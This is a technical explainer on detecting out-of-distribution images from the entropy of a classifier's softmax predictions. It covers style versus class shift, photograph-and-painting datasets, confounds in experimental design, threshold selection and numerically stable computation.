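# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by the entropy of a classifier's predictions, tested on photographs and paintings

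## What the detector does and why paintings are used to test it

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. One of the simplest methods uses only the model's output. An image classifier gives each image a probability for every class, and the method flags an image as unfamiliar if the probability is spread over many classes rather than concentrated on one. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, a quantity from information theory.

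One way to test the method is to give a classifier trained on photographs some new photographs and some paintings, and check whether its predictions have higher entropy for the paintings. The test is easy to run but harder to interpret, because a painting can differ from the training photographs in style, subject or both, and researchers disagree about which of these differences a detector should catch.

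### From an image to a list of probabilities

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Its developers collect labelled examples, say photographs marked "dog", "cat" or "horse", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. For a new image the trained program computes one raw number per class, the logit. A higher logit means more evidence for that class relative to the others. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, its probability is

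$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog logits of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. These probabilities are the predictive distribution for the image.

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. Given a photograph of a violin, the classifier has to divide all the probability among dog, cat and horse, since the formula has no term for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between the logits, so logits of −1, −4 and −5 give exactly the same three probabilities as 5, 2 and 1. An image that fits every class badly can therefore still get a high probability for "dog", provided it fits "dog" least badly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection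 Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that separates cats from dogs and is then shown an airplane. If the airplane shares a feature that distinguishes one animal from the other, the classifier may label it with high confidence, because training on cats and dogs gave it no reason to learn what sets both apart from aircraft.

### Entropy and the detection rule

The entropy of a predictive distribution is

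$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The formula averages $-\log p_k$ over the classes, weighting each class by its probability. This term is small for a likely class and large for an unlikely one. The entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\log K$, when $K$ classes share it equally. For three classes, the maximum is 1.10 nats.

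The dog above has an entropy of 0.27 nats. A violin with logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 would get probabilities of 0.391, 0.320 and 0.289 and an entropy of 1.09, almost the maximum. The detector compares the entropy with a threshold $t$:

flag the image if $H > t$, and accept it otherwise.

At $t = 0.8$ the detector accepts the dog and flags the violin, but these logits were chosen to give that result. A violin with logits of 5, 2 and 1 would have the same entropy as the dog, so the detector would accept it.

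Other detectors work the same way but use a different score. The best-known alternative uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the top class, and flags an image when that probability is low. Li and colleagues put entropy and MSP in one family and object that both measure uncertainty about which known label is right, rather than uncertainty about where the image came from. The entropy detector relies on these two kinds of uncertainty rising together, which has to be checked for each classifier and each set of unfamiliar images.

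### A painted dog and a photographed violin

Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), which here means photographs of the trained classes. Inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD), and researchers distinguish two ways in which they can differ.

Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. For an image $X$ with label $Y$, $P_{\text{test}}(X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(X)$ while $P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X)$. Li and colleagues give image noise, the change from handwritten to typed characters, and the change from natural images to cartoons as examples. Semantic shift introduces classes that the training data lacked. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines it as a shift in which the training and test data have no classes in common. Formal definitions differ slightly on which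 distribution changes, though in each case the detector's problem is new classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) puts the change in $P(Y)$, the frequencies of the labels, while *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts it in $P(Y \mid X)$.

Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs and has a class for dogs but none for violins. A photographed dog is in-distribution (ID). A painted dog is a covariate shift because only the style has changed, and a photographed violin is a semantic shift because only the class has changed. A painted violin combines both shifts.

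Paintings are useful test material because a painter can change nearly everything about how a dog looks and still leave a picture whose right label is "dog". An experimenter can therefore keep the subjects the same and change only the style, and several collections of artwork with class labels exist for this purpose. If the experimenter doesn't control the subjects, high entropy on a set of paintings is ambiguous. The brushwork may be responsible, or the set may contain many subjects, such as violins, saints and fruit bowls, that would have given high entropy as photographs too.

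The two kinds of shift are not always as easy to separate as they are in the four images. Covariate shift comes in degrees, and a nearly photographic oil portrait of a dog is a much smaller change than a cubist one. Whether a change counts as one of style or class can also depend on what the classifier has learned. Yang and colleagues describe a classifier with only two classes, dog and vehicle, which may have learned to tell animals from vehicles. It is then unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unusual example of the dog class. Anthony and colleagues define OOD separately for each of their experiments, arguing that a fixed boundary would require assuming a perfect detector.

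### Which images the detector should flag

"Detecting OOD inputs" can mean noticing any change of source, noticing new classes only, or noticing likely mistakes. All three goals require flagging the photographed violin, but only some require flagging the painted dog.

| Image | What has changed | Any change of source | New classes only | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed dog | Nothing | Accept | Accept | Flag only if misclassified |
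| Painted dog | Style | Flag | Accept | Flag only if misclassified |
| Photographed violin | Class | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Painted violin | Style and class | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Medicine offers the clearest case for flagging every change of source. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using images free of ink marks, rulers and colour charts, and then counted images with ink or colour charts as OOD. Ink on the skin doesn't change the diagnosis, so this is a covariate shift. But such marks can make the classifier less accurate, and the image's accompanying records don't mention them, so a detector has to find them in the image itself. On this view, a detector should flag a painted dog because the classifier's performance on photographs is no evidence of its performance on paintings.

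*COOkeD* (2025) takes the opposite position. It defines the aim of OOD detection as identifying semantic shift and treats covariate-shifted images as ID, because a classifier should be able to handle its own classes in a different style or light. Flagging a painting of a dog is therefore a false alarm if dogs are one of the classifier's classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) had already argued at greater length that a good model should generalise beyond its training data, so a benchmark that rewards a detector for rejecting familiar classes in an unfamiliar style works against the model's purpose. It also found that leading detectors of the time relied heavily on covariate shift and could easily reject such images.

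In failure detection, the goal is to notice the classifier's likely mistakes, regardless of where an image came from. An image counts as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD if it does not, so a violin always counts as OOD because no available label is right. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) credits Averly and Chao with a single criterion of this kind for both sorts of shift, and presents the approach as a response to the crude practice of treating all covariate-shifted images as ID or all as OOD. The drawback is that the correct answer depends on the classifier as well as the image. If one classifier labels a painted dog correctly and another calls it a horse, the painting should pass the first classifier's detector and set off the second's.

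The choice of goal can reverse which detector looks better. Yang and colleagues compared scores on 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar inputs were 31,807 images from 637 other classes. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random OOD image scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID image, where 50% is chance. For noticing new classes, MSP reached 79.8% and a rival score, the largest raw logit, reached 80.5%. For noticing mistakes, MSP led by 86.9% to 84.1%. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically, but differed on ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier got wrong. The largest logit ranked more of these as familiar, which helps if the goal is to accept every known class but hurts if it is to catch errors.

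For paintings, the conflict between goals affects more than scoring. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks, and the altered copies of images they train on, to keep predictions the same under covariate shift. A classifier that labels a painted dog "dog" with a probability of 0.99 has done what its designers wanted, but the entropy of its prediction is close to zero, so a detector meant to notice any change of source misses the painting. Improving the classifier would therefore make this detector worse. Entropy seems better suited to failure detection, since uncertainty about the label is at least related to getting the label wrong.

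### Where the method comes from

The idea of detecting unfamiliar inputs from softmax outputs owes much to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). In one experiment, they trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on notMNIST, a set of letters in printed typefaces, so both the class and the style changed. Using the top-class probability as the score, they got an AUROC of 85%, but the network's average confidence on the letters was 92%.

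Both figures can hold because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A letter with a confidence of 92% is detectable if most digits score higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high confidence to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability, so nearly even distributions are rare even for strange inputs. The same digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. A probability of 0.92 is therefore not a 92% chance of being right, but it can still help identify an unfamiliar image when compared with the probabilities that familiar images get.

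A larger visible change also didn't reliably make detection easier. The same network separated MNIST digits from the handwritten characters in Omniglot with an AUROC of 96%, compared with 85% for printed letters, even though Omniglot is closer to MNIST in style.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictive distribution from a uniform one as a score, and reported results highly correlated with those of MSP. This divergence equals $\log K - H$, so for a fixed number of classes $K$, it ranks images in exactly the reverse order of the entropy $H$.

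*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) plots one entropy histogram for familiar images and another for unfamiliar ones, as a test on photographs and paintings does. It tests ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks. On the familiar images, MNIST digits, the entropies clustered near zero, as they should. On the unfamiliar ones, notMNIST letters, the entropies rose as the ensemble grew. A competing method, which repeatedly runs one network with random parts switched off, left a cluster of letters with entropies near zero. The networks in the ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

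Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained on the dog classes of ImageNet and tested on dogs and non-dogs. Both test sets were photographs, so only the class changed. The uncertainty estimates on non-dogs improved as the ensemble grew. None of their histograms isolates a change of style, as a test on paintings of dogs would.

Researchers still use entropy as a baseline. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a network to sort telescope images of galaxies into nine shapes, then tested it on about 15,000 galaxies of other kinds from the same survey, most of them merging or irregular. With ordinary softmax training, the network classified galaxies of the nine familiar shapes with 97.5% accuracy. Its predictions for the unfamiliar galaxies had only slightly higher entropy on average, and the entropy histograms for familiar and unfamiliar galaxies overlapped heavily. A different training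 objective, which bases the logits on an image's distance from a learned reference point for each class, moved the histograms further apart.

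## Choosing the photographs and the paintings

To tell the effect of brushwork from the effect of unfamiliar subjects, an experimenter needs four groups of images. For the classifier that knows dogs but not violins, they are:

| | Known class | Unknown class |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Photographed dogs (in-distribution) | Photographed violins (semantic shift) |
| Painting | Painted dogs (covariate shift) | Painted violins (both shifts) |

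Any two groups in the same row or column are meant to differ in only one respect. Comparing photographed dogs with painted dogs shows the effect of style, and comparing photographed dogs with photographed violins shows the effect of a new class. The second comparison is useful even if only paintings are of interest, because if a detector misses photographed violins, it has a problem that paintings didn't cause. Comparing painted dogs with painted violins shows whether new classes are still detectable when every image is a painting, which matters most to someone who wants the detector to accept familiar subjects in any style. Comparing photographed violins with painted violins shows whether style has any further effect when the class is already new.

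Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built a test on the same principle from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts. The training images were all taken in 2019 with a new camera system in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Each test set changed one of these attributes (shops in France, pictures from 2017 or 2018, or an older camera) and kept the others fixed. The researchers complained that earlier datasets varied several factors at once in unspecified ways, which made it hard to determine what helps or hurts a classifier.

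### Why arbitrary paintings give an ambiguous answer

The tempting shortcut is to compare photographs of the known classes with whatever paintings are to hand. Suppose a share $q$ of those paintings shows a known class, and write $\bar H$ for the mean entropy of a group. The gap between the paintings and the photographs is then

$$\bar H_{\text{paintings}} - \bar H_{\text{photo, known}} = \left(\bar H_{\text{painting, known}} - \bar H_{\text{photo, known}}\right) + (1-q)\left(\bar H_{\text{painting, unknown}} - \bar H_{\text{painting, known}}\right)$$

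The first bracket is the effect of style and the second is the effect of class among paintings. In an invented example, one classifier has a mean entropy of 0.30 nats on known photographs, 0.70 on known paintings and 1.00 on unknown paintings. If a tenth of the paintings show a known class, the gap is 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.67 nats. Another classifier is unaffected by style, with a mean entropy of 0.30 on both known groups and 1.04 on unknown paintings. Its gap is 0.9 × 0.74, which is also 0.67. The shortcut therefore can't distinguish a classifier that is less certain about painted dogs than photographed dogs from one that is equally certain about both.

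AUROC has the same weakness. The AUROC for the mixed set is the average of the AUROCs for paintings of known and unknown subjects, weighted by $q$ and $1-q$. If $q = 0.1$, paintings of unknown subjects get 90% of the weight.

### Collections with object labels

Filling in the table requires photographs and artwork that share a list of object classes. Researchers commonly use four collections, three of which divide their images by style or source into groups called domains.

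| Collection | Images | Classes | Photographs | Artwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 1,670 | 2,048 paintings, with cartoons and sketches kept separate |
| Office-Home | About 15,500 | 65 | "Real-World" and "Product" domains | "Art" domain, which mixes paintings, sketches and ornamentation |
| DomainNet | About 600,000 | 345 | "Real" domain, about 510 per class | "Painting" domain, about 220 per class |
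| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | None of its own | Paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, sculptures and more |

Li, Yang and colleagues assembled PACS (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). Its classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The counts per domain in the table come from *Fuse and Attend* (2022). PACS has a clean painting domain, but so few classes that holding some out as unknown leaves the classifier very few to learn. One way round this is to run the test seven times, holding out a different class each time. The two domains also differ in source, since the paintings came from Google Images, while the photographs came partly from there and partly from two older research collections, Caltech256 and Sketchy.

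Office-Home covers everyday objects. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2017) took its Art and Real-World images from websites such as DeviantArt and Flickr, and its Product images, which have no background, from Amazon. They filtered the images by hand for quality, size and content. Each domain has about 60 images per class on average, but the smallest class in Art has only 15, so a single image changes that class's detection rate by almost seven percentage points.

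Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) built DomainNet, described in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, by typing a class name and a domain name into image search engines, for example "aeroplane painting". Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing mismatches, and an image stayed only if both annotators assigned to it agreed. The "paintings" are therefore any images that a search engine returned for that word and two annotators accepted. The filtering cut 1.2 million downloads to 423,500 images, to which Peng and colleagues added 172,500 doodles from an online drawing game. The averages per class imply about 76,000 paintings and 176,000 real images, enough to hold out a hundred classes and still train on the rest.

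ImageNet-R needs the most sorting. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for renditions of ImageNet classes using words such as "painting", "origami", "embroidery", "plush object", "tattoo" and "video game". A picture of a plush strawberry is a photograph of a real object, so an experimenter interested in paintings has to separate them from the other renditions first. The collection is also weighted towards subjects that people like to depict. Strawberries, for example, were included partly because renditions of them were easier to find than renditions of radiators.

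ImageNet-R has no photographs of the individual objects its images depict, so *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used ImageNet validation photographs of the same 200 classes as the baseline and restricted the classifier's predictions to those classes. The restriction has to apply to both sets because entropy can reach 6.91 nats with 1,000 classes but only 5.30 with 200. Restricting only one set would create a gap in entropy due to the number of classes rather than the images.

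A standard ImageNet classifier is trained on all 200 ImageNet-R classes, so ImageNet-R supplies only artwork of known classes. The ImageNet-OOD photographs described earlier show classes outside ImageNet-1K and could serve as the photographs of unknown classes. Paintings of unknown classes would still have to come from elsewhere.

WikiArt, a large online collection of paintings, labels them by artist, style and genre, so a painting labelled "Impressionism" and "landscape" may or may not contain a horse. Genre can also mislead, since a portrait counts as a known class for any classifier that has a "person" class. Museum collections can have the same problem. *Insights From A Large-Scale Database of Material Depictions In Paintings* (Lin, Van Zuijlen and colleagues, 2020) describes 19,000 paintings from nine galleries, labelled by the materials they depict, such as fabric, metal and skin. To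 use either source in the two-by-two design, somebody has to look at the paintings and record which known objects each one contains. A few hundred paintings would be enough for a first test.

Pooling all artwork to get a larger sample is also a mistake, because the combined result could hide opposite results for different art forms. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020) found that training on paintings or on DomainNet's more realistic shaded sketches made classifiers more robust, while training on the sparse line sketches in PACS or the doodles in DomainNet could make them less robust. The proposed explanation is that paintings keep many realistic cues that line drawings leave out.

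### The Office-Home split into known and unknown classes

Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, used Office-Home in a design close to the two-by-two one. Following an earlier convention, they sorted the 65 class names alphabetically and treated the first 25 as known and the other 40 as unknown. The known classes appear in two domains, one familiar and one new, while the unknown classes appear only in the new domain.

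With Real-World photographs as the familiar domain and Art as the new one, this gives photographs of known classes, art of known classes and art of unknown classes, but no photographs of unknown classes. Without them, the effect of class can be measured only within the artwork, and any comparison between familiar photographs and unknown classes also changes the style. Office-Home already has Real-World photographs of all 65 classes, so the missing group can be added without collecting new images.

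A version for the entropy detector would run as follows.

1. Train a classifier with 25 outputs on Real-World photographs of the known classes, and keep some of those photographs back.
2. Remove the sketches and ornaments from the Art domain.
3. Compute entropies for the held-back photographs, the paintings of the 25 known classes, the photographs of the 40 unknown classes and the paintings of those 40.
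4. Repeat with several random choices of 25 known classes.

The last step checks whether the results depend on the alphabetical split. Alphabetical order ignores meaning, so similar classes such as forks and spoons can land on opposite sides of the split. If a classifier knows forks, a spoon is hard to detect as unfamiliar, while a radio is probably easy. If the results change a lot from one random split to another, they depend heavily on the choice of classes.

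### Other differences between the two sets

Photographs and paintings in these collections also differ in ways unrelated to paint, and many of these differences could change the entropy.

Image size is easy to overlook. In Office-Home, the Art images range from 117 × 85 pixels to 4384 × 2686, and the Real-World images from 88 × 80 to 6500 × 4900. A classifier usually takes inputs of one fixed size, so software enlarges the small images, which blurs them, and shrinks the large ones. Compression also leaves marks on images, and the description of Office-Home doesn't give the compression settings. Copies of a dataset differ too. For example, *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) used a version of Office-Home that other researchers had already shrunk and preprocessed.

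A quick check is to train a simple classifier to tell paintings from photographs using only width, height and file size. If it does much better than chance, the sets need matching. Lost detail can't be restored, so matching them means degrading the better set, by shrinking the photographs to the sizes of the paintings and saving both sets with the same compression. The photographs' entropies can then be measured again to see whether they change.

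The framing of each image should be checked by eye. A reproduction may include a gilt frame, a strip of wall or a caption, and the central crop that many classifiers apply can cut off the head in a full-length portrait. The subject may also be smaller than in a typical photograph, like a dog in the corner of a hunting scene. Hendrycks and colleagues treated object size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom as separate shifts in a test on photographs of clothing, with no change of style. For paintings, the effect of framing can be checked by cropping both the paintings and the photographs around their subjects and comparing the entropies before and after. Pasting frames around some photographs would show how much a frame alone affects the entropy.

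A painting of a rider on a horse contains two PACS classes. A classifier that divides its probability between "person" and "horse" has high entropy because both are present, and the painting's style may have no effect. The graduate students who checked ImageNet-R removed images with multiple labels, and the same rule should apply to the photographs. For the unknown classes, a painting of a violin is unsuitable if it also shows a violinist, because "person" is one of the classes the classifier was trained on.

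If the photographs and paintings contain different proportions of each class, their mean entropies can differ even when style has no effect. Suppose dogs have a mean entropy of 0.1 nats and houses 0.6, in photographs and paintings alike. If 80% of the photographs show dogs and 20% show houses, the overall mean for photographs is 0.2 nats. If the proportions are reversed in the paintings, their mean is 0.5 nats. The difference of 0.3 nats could be mistaken for an effect of style, but it comes entirely from the class proportions. Using the same number of images of each class in both sets removes the problem, as does computing the difference within each class and then averaging.

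Styles and periods can be unbalanced in the same way. Vijendran, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BOOST* that some contents and styles are much more common than others in painting datasets. They also review work on imaging bias, in which ageing, lighting or the quality of the digital copy alters the measured colour and texture. The entropy test may flag an old varnished panel as unfamiliar because it is brown. Reporting results by style or period helps, as does including a control set of photographs with the same colour cast.

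Duplicates can make the sample look larger than it is, as when a famous painting appears in many scans. A photograph can also appear in both the training and the test set, where its entropy will be misleadingly low. Exact file matching misses resized or mirrored copies. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, had to exclude mirrored duplicates when they added an existing set of line drawings to ImageNet-R. A better check is to find each test image's nearest neighbours by visual similarity and inspect the closest pairs. All copies of one work should stay in the same part of the data.

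Photographs can also be unfamiliar to a classifier. ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's validation photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite an 11–14% drop in accuracy on it across many networks. Later researchers traced much of the drop to statistical biases in how the new set was built, and estimated a drop of 3.6% after correcting for them. So test photographs from a new source may also raise entropy, which would make the paintings look less distinctive than they are. If the photographs instead come from the training collection and the paintings from somewhere else, as partly happens in PACS, the change of source can add to the apparent effect of style.

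A second set of photographs, with the same classes but from another source, can help check whether entropy rises because the images are paintings. Office-Home includes such a set. A classifier trained on its Real-World images can be tested on its Product images, which are also photographs. If entropy rises about as much on the Product images as on the paintings, there is little reason to attribute the rise to the medium.

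### Whether the classifier has already seen paintings

Paintings test a detector's response to a new style only if the classifier has not already learned from paintings. Many image classifiers start from a network pretrained on a larger collection of images, which the experimenter then trains further on the chosen classes. Even if this further training uses only photographs, the pretraining collection may have contained thousands of paintings.

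ImageNet is a fairly safe starting point. Hendrycks and colleagues report that its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", although a few classes, such as "triceratops", already have many renditions. They also tested a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. They did not count its better results on ImageNet-R as evidence for pretraining in general, because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet leaves them out. The same doubt applies to any network pretrained on web images that weren't filtered for artwork.

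A more direct problem with ready-made PACS classifiers is that they are usually trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023) followed this protocol with an ImageNet-pretrained network in *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, and Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) still measured accuracy on a left-out domain for 48 networks in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*. When paintings are left out, the classifier trains on photographs, cartoons and sketches. That suits research on coping with new styles, but it means the classifier's in-distribution images are not just photographs. For the entropy test, the experimenter should train on the photo domain alone.

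Painted textures can also enter the training data through data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) describes a method that restyles training images, in one version using paintings from the Painter by Numbers collection. A classifier trained this way has been trained on many images of dogs with painted textures, even if none of them was an actual painting.

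Wang and Li started their Office-Home experiments from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes include many household objects. Some of the 40 unknown classes were therefore probably familiar to the network from pretraining, and unknown only in that the final list of 25 classes did not include them.

The cleanest way to avoid exposing the network to unfamiliar inputs before the test is to train it from scratch on photographs of the known classes. DomainNet is large enough for that, but the 1,670 photographs in PACS are probably too few to train a good classifier. With a small collection, a reasonable compromise is to use an ImageNet-pretrained network, check which unknown classes are also in ImageNet, and report them with the results. Repeating the test with a network pretrained on artwork would show how much prior exposure matters.

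### Which images to hold back

Photographs of the known classes have four uses, and each needs its own images:

- training the classifier
- choosing its settings, such as how long to train
- setting the entropy threshold
- reporting the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar photographs that the detector flags

Training photographs can't be used to set the threshold because the classifier has fitted them, so their entropies tend to be lower than those of new photographs. A threshold based on them would be too low and would flag too many new photographs. Reporting the false-alarm rate also requires images that weren't used to set the threshold, because if the threshold is placed so that 5% of a set lies above it, the false-alarm rate on that set is 5% by construction.

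A small collection leaves few photographs for uses other than training. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* divides each PACS domain into 90% for training and 10% for validation, which leaves about 167 photographs outside the training set. A threshold that accepts 95% of them depends on the eight with the highest entropy. Even if all 167 were used only to measure the false-alarm rate, and the true rate were 5%, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points. Dividing them among three uses leaves even fewer for each, so in PACS it is better to train on fewer photographs and hold back more. In DomainNet, a tenth of the real images is about 17,600, which is enough for all three uses.

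Every painting and every image of an unknown class belongs to the reporting set, because the detector is supposed to cope with inputs that nobody anticipated. If the experimenter chooses the threshold that best separates these photographs from these paintings, the result is a detector of paintings, and its score does not indicate how it would handle X-rays or satellite pictures.

Wang and Li report how large the advantage can be, though not on artwork. Their familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and their unknown images were photographs of house numbers. When a threshold on an ordinary classifier's top-class probability was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 48.5% of the house numbers. A method trained on an unlabelled mixture containing house numbers accepted 0.8%. However, the mixture also contained noisy versions of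 the familiar images, and this method classified only 37.6% of noisy test images correctly, against 75.1% for the ordinary classifier. Wang and Li's own method also learns from such a mixture but avoids most of this loss of accuracy.

Learning from unlabelled mixtures is legitimate if a system can collect images where it operates before it has to judge them, as Wang and Li assume, but it does not test how the system handles unforeseen inputs. Two of their other practices also suit the entropy test. They set the threshold from familiar images alone, and they chose their method's settings by its accuracy on familiar validation images, so they used no labelled unknowns for either choice.

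An experimenter can also tune the detector on paintings without training it on them. This happens if they try entropy and then top-class probability, or three image sizes, or five versions of the network, and keep whichever flags the most paintings. If a choice does require unfamiliar images, they can use the cartoons in PACS or the clipart in Office-Home, provided they report this with the results. Somebody has to remove frames, duplicates and wrong labels from the set of paintings, but they should fix the rules for this before anyone computes an entropy. Otherwise it is too easy to find reasons to exclude low-entropy paintings, which are the ones the detector misses.

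## Computing the entropy of each prediction

Scoring each photograph and painting by entropy takes four steps: preprocessing the image, running the classifier to get the logits, converting the logits to log-probabilities, and computing the entropy. The steps must be the same for both sets, because a difference in processing could look like an effect of style.

### From the image file to the logits

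A classifier expects images of a fixed size with pixel values on a certain scale. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the manual for a widely used collection of ready-made classifiers, there is no standard way to preprocess an image. The right preprocessing can differ even between two versions of the same network, and the wrong one can lower accuracy. The collection therefore supplies the preprocessing with each set of weights, the numbers a network learned in training. The experimenter should apply this preprocessing unchanged to both photographs and paintings.

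People are most likely to treat the two sets differently when normalising colour. Preprocessing usually subtracts an average colour and divides by a standard deviation, both taken from the training photographs. Recomputing these values for the paintings would make a brown panel less brown, removing part of the difference that the test should measure. Eclipse Aidge's *CIFAR-10 vs GTSRB DNN uncertainty estimation using Monte Carlo Dropout*, a tutorial with code for a similar test, avoids this problem. It compares CIFAR-10 photographs with German traffic signs, resizing both sets to 128 × 128 pixels and applying the same colour statistics to them.

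The network also has to be in evaluation mode, which affects two common components. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and evaluation mode stops this. Batch normalisation rescales the network's internal values, using the average and spread of the current batch of images in training mode and stored estimates in evaluation mode, as a PyTorch forum thread, *'model.eval()' vs 'with torch.no_grad()'*, explains. If the experimenter forgets to switch modes, each painting's entropy depends on which other paintings are in its batch. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* says that the user must set the mode, and that people sometimes confuse this with turning off gradient calculations, which is a separate setting. An easy check is to score the same images twice in a different order, since the entropies should match except for rounding.

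### From the logits to the entropy

Computing the softmax exactly as written can fail, because exponentials quickly outgrow what a computer can store. In the common 16-bit format the largest number is 65,504, so a logit of 12 is already too large. The remedy is to subtract the largest logit, $m = \max_j z_j$, from all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The log-probabilities are then

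$$\log p_k = z_k - m - \log \sum_j e^{z_j - m}$$

The largest exponent is now 0, so nothing overflows. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analysed the rounding errors and found the shifted and unshifted formulas similarly accurate.

Computing the log-probabilities directly is also better than computing the probabilities and then taking their logarithms. One user in the forum thread *Justification for LogSoftmax being better than Log(Softmax)* tried both on three logits spaced 1,000 apart. The direct method gave −2000, −1000 and 0, while the two-step method gave minus infinity for the first two. The entropy formula would then multiply minus infinity by a probability of zero, for which most software returns "not a number" instead of the correct value, zero.

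In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
load the classifier and switch it to evaluation mode
for each image, photograph or painting:
    x    = preprocess(image)           # same function for both sets
    z    = classifier(x)               # K logits
    s    = z - max(z)
    logp = s - log(sum(exp(s)))        # natural logarithm
    H    = -sum(exp(logp) * logp)      # entropy in nats
    save the image's name, group, class, z and H
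```

Saving the logits makes it possible to try another score later without rerunning the classifier. Equal logits should give an entropy of exactly $\ln K$, and every score should lie between 0 and $\ln K$, within rounding error.

Ready-made code may give slightly different entropies. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.entropy* raises every probability below 0.0000001 to that value before taking logarithms. With 1,000 classes, this can add at most about 0.0016 nats, far too little to affect a threshold of 0.5. Rounding the saved scores to two decimals is riskier, because many predictions can have entropies close to zero. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) compares handwritten digits with pictures of clothing and includes a close-up of the range from 0 to 0.12 nats to show how the two sets differ there. Rounding to two decimals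 would leave only 13 possible values in that range.

### Two predictions worked by hand

The table gives invented predictions from a classifier with the seven PACS classes for a photograph and a painting of a dog. It also gives each class's contribution to the entropy.

| Class | Photograph: $p$ | $-p \ln p$ | Painting: $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.058 | 0.40 | 0.367 |
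| Horse | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| Elephant | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| Giraffe | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.202 |
| Person | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.06 | 0.169 |
| House | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.04 | 0.129 |
| Guitar | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.02 | 0.078 |
| Total | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.58 |

The maximum entropy for seven classes is $\ln 7 = 1.95$ nats. In the photograph's prediction, the six unlikely classes share 6% of the probability but contribute more than four fifths of the entropy. The score is therefore quite sensitive to how much probability falls outside the top class.

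An entropy $H$ is easier to picture as $e^H$, the number of equally likely classes that would give the same entropy. This is 1.4 for the photograph and 4.8 for the painting. Some software uses base-2 logarithms and reports entropy in bits instead of nats, which makes each value 1.44 times as large, or 0.48 for the photograph and 2.27 for the painting. A threshold copied from such software must be divided by 1.44 before it is used with entropies in nats.

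### Classifiers with different numbers of classes

An entropy of 1.58 nats is 81% of the maximum for seven classes but only 23% of the maximum for 1,000. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, puts every classifier on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not change which inputs a single classifier flags, because it divides every score and the threshold by the same number. Scores of 0 and 1 mean the same thing for every classifier, but scores in between are not directly comparable.

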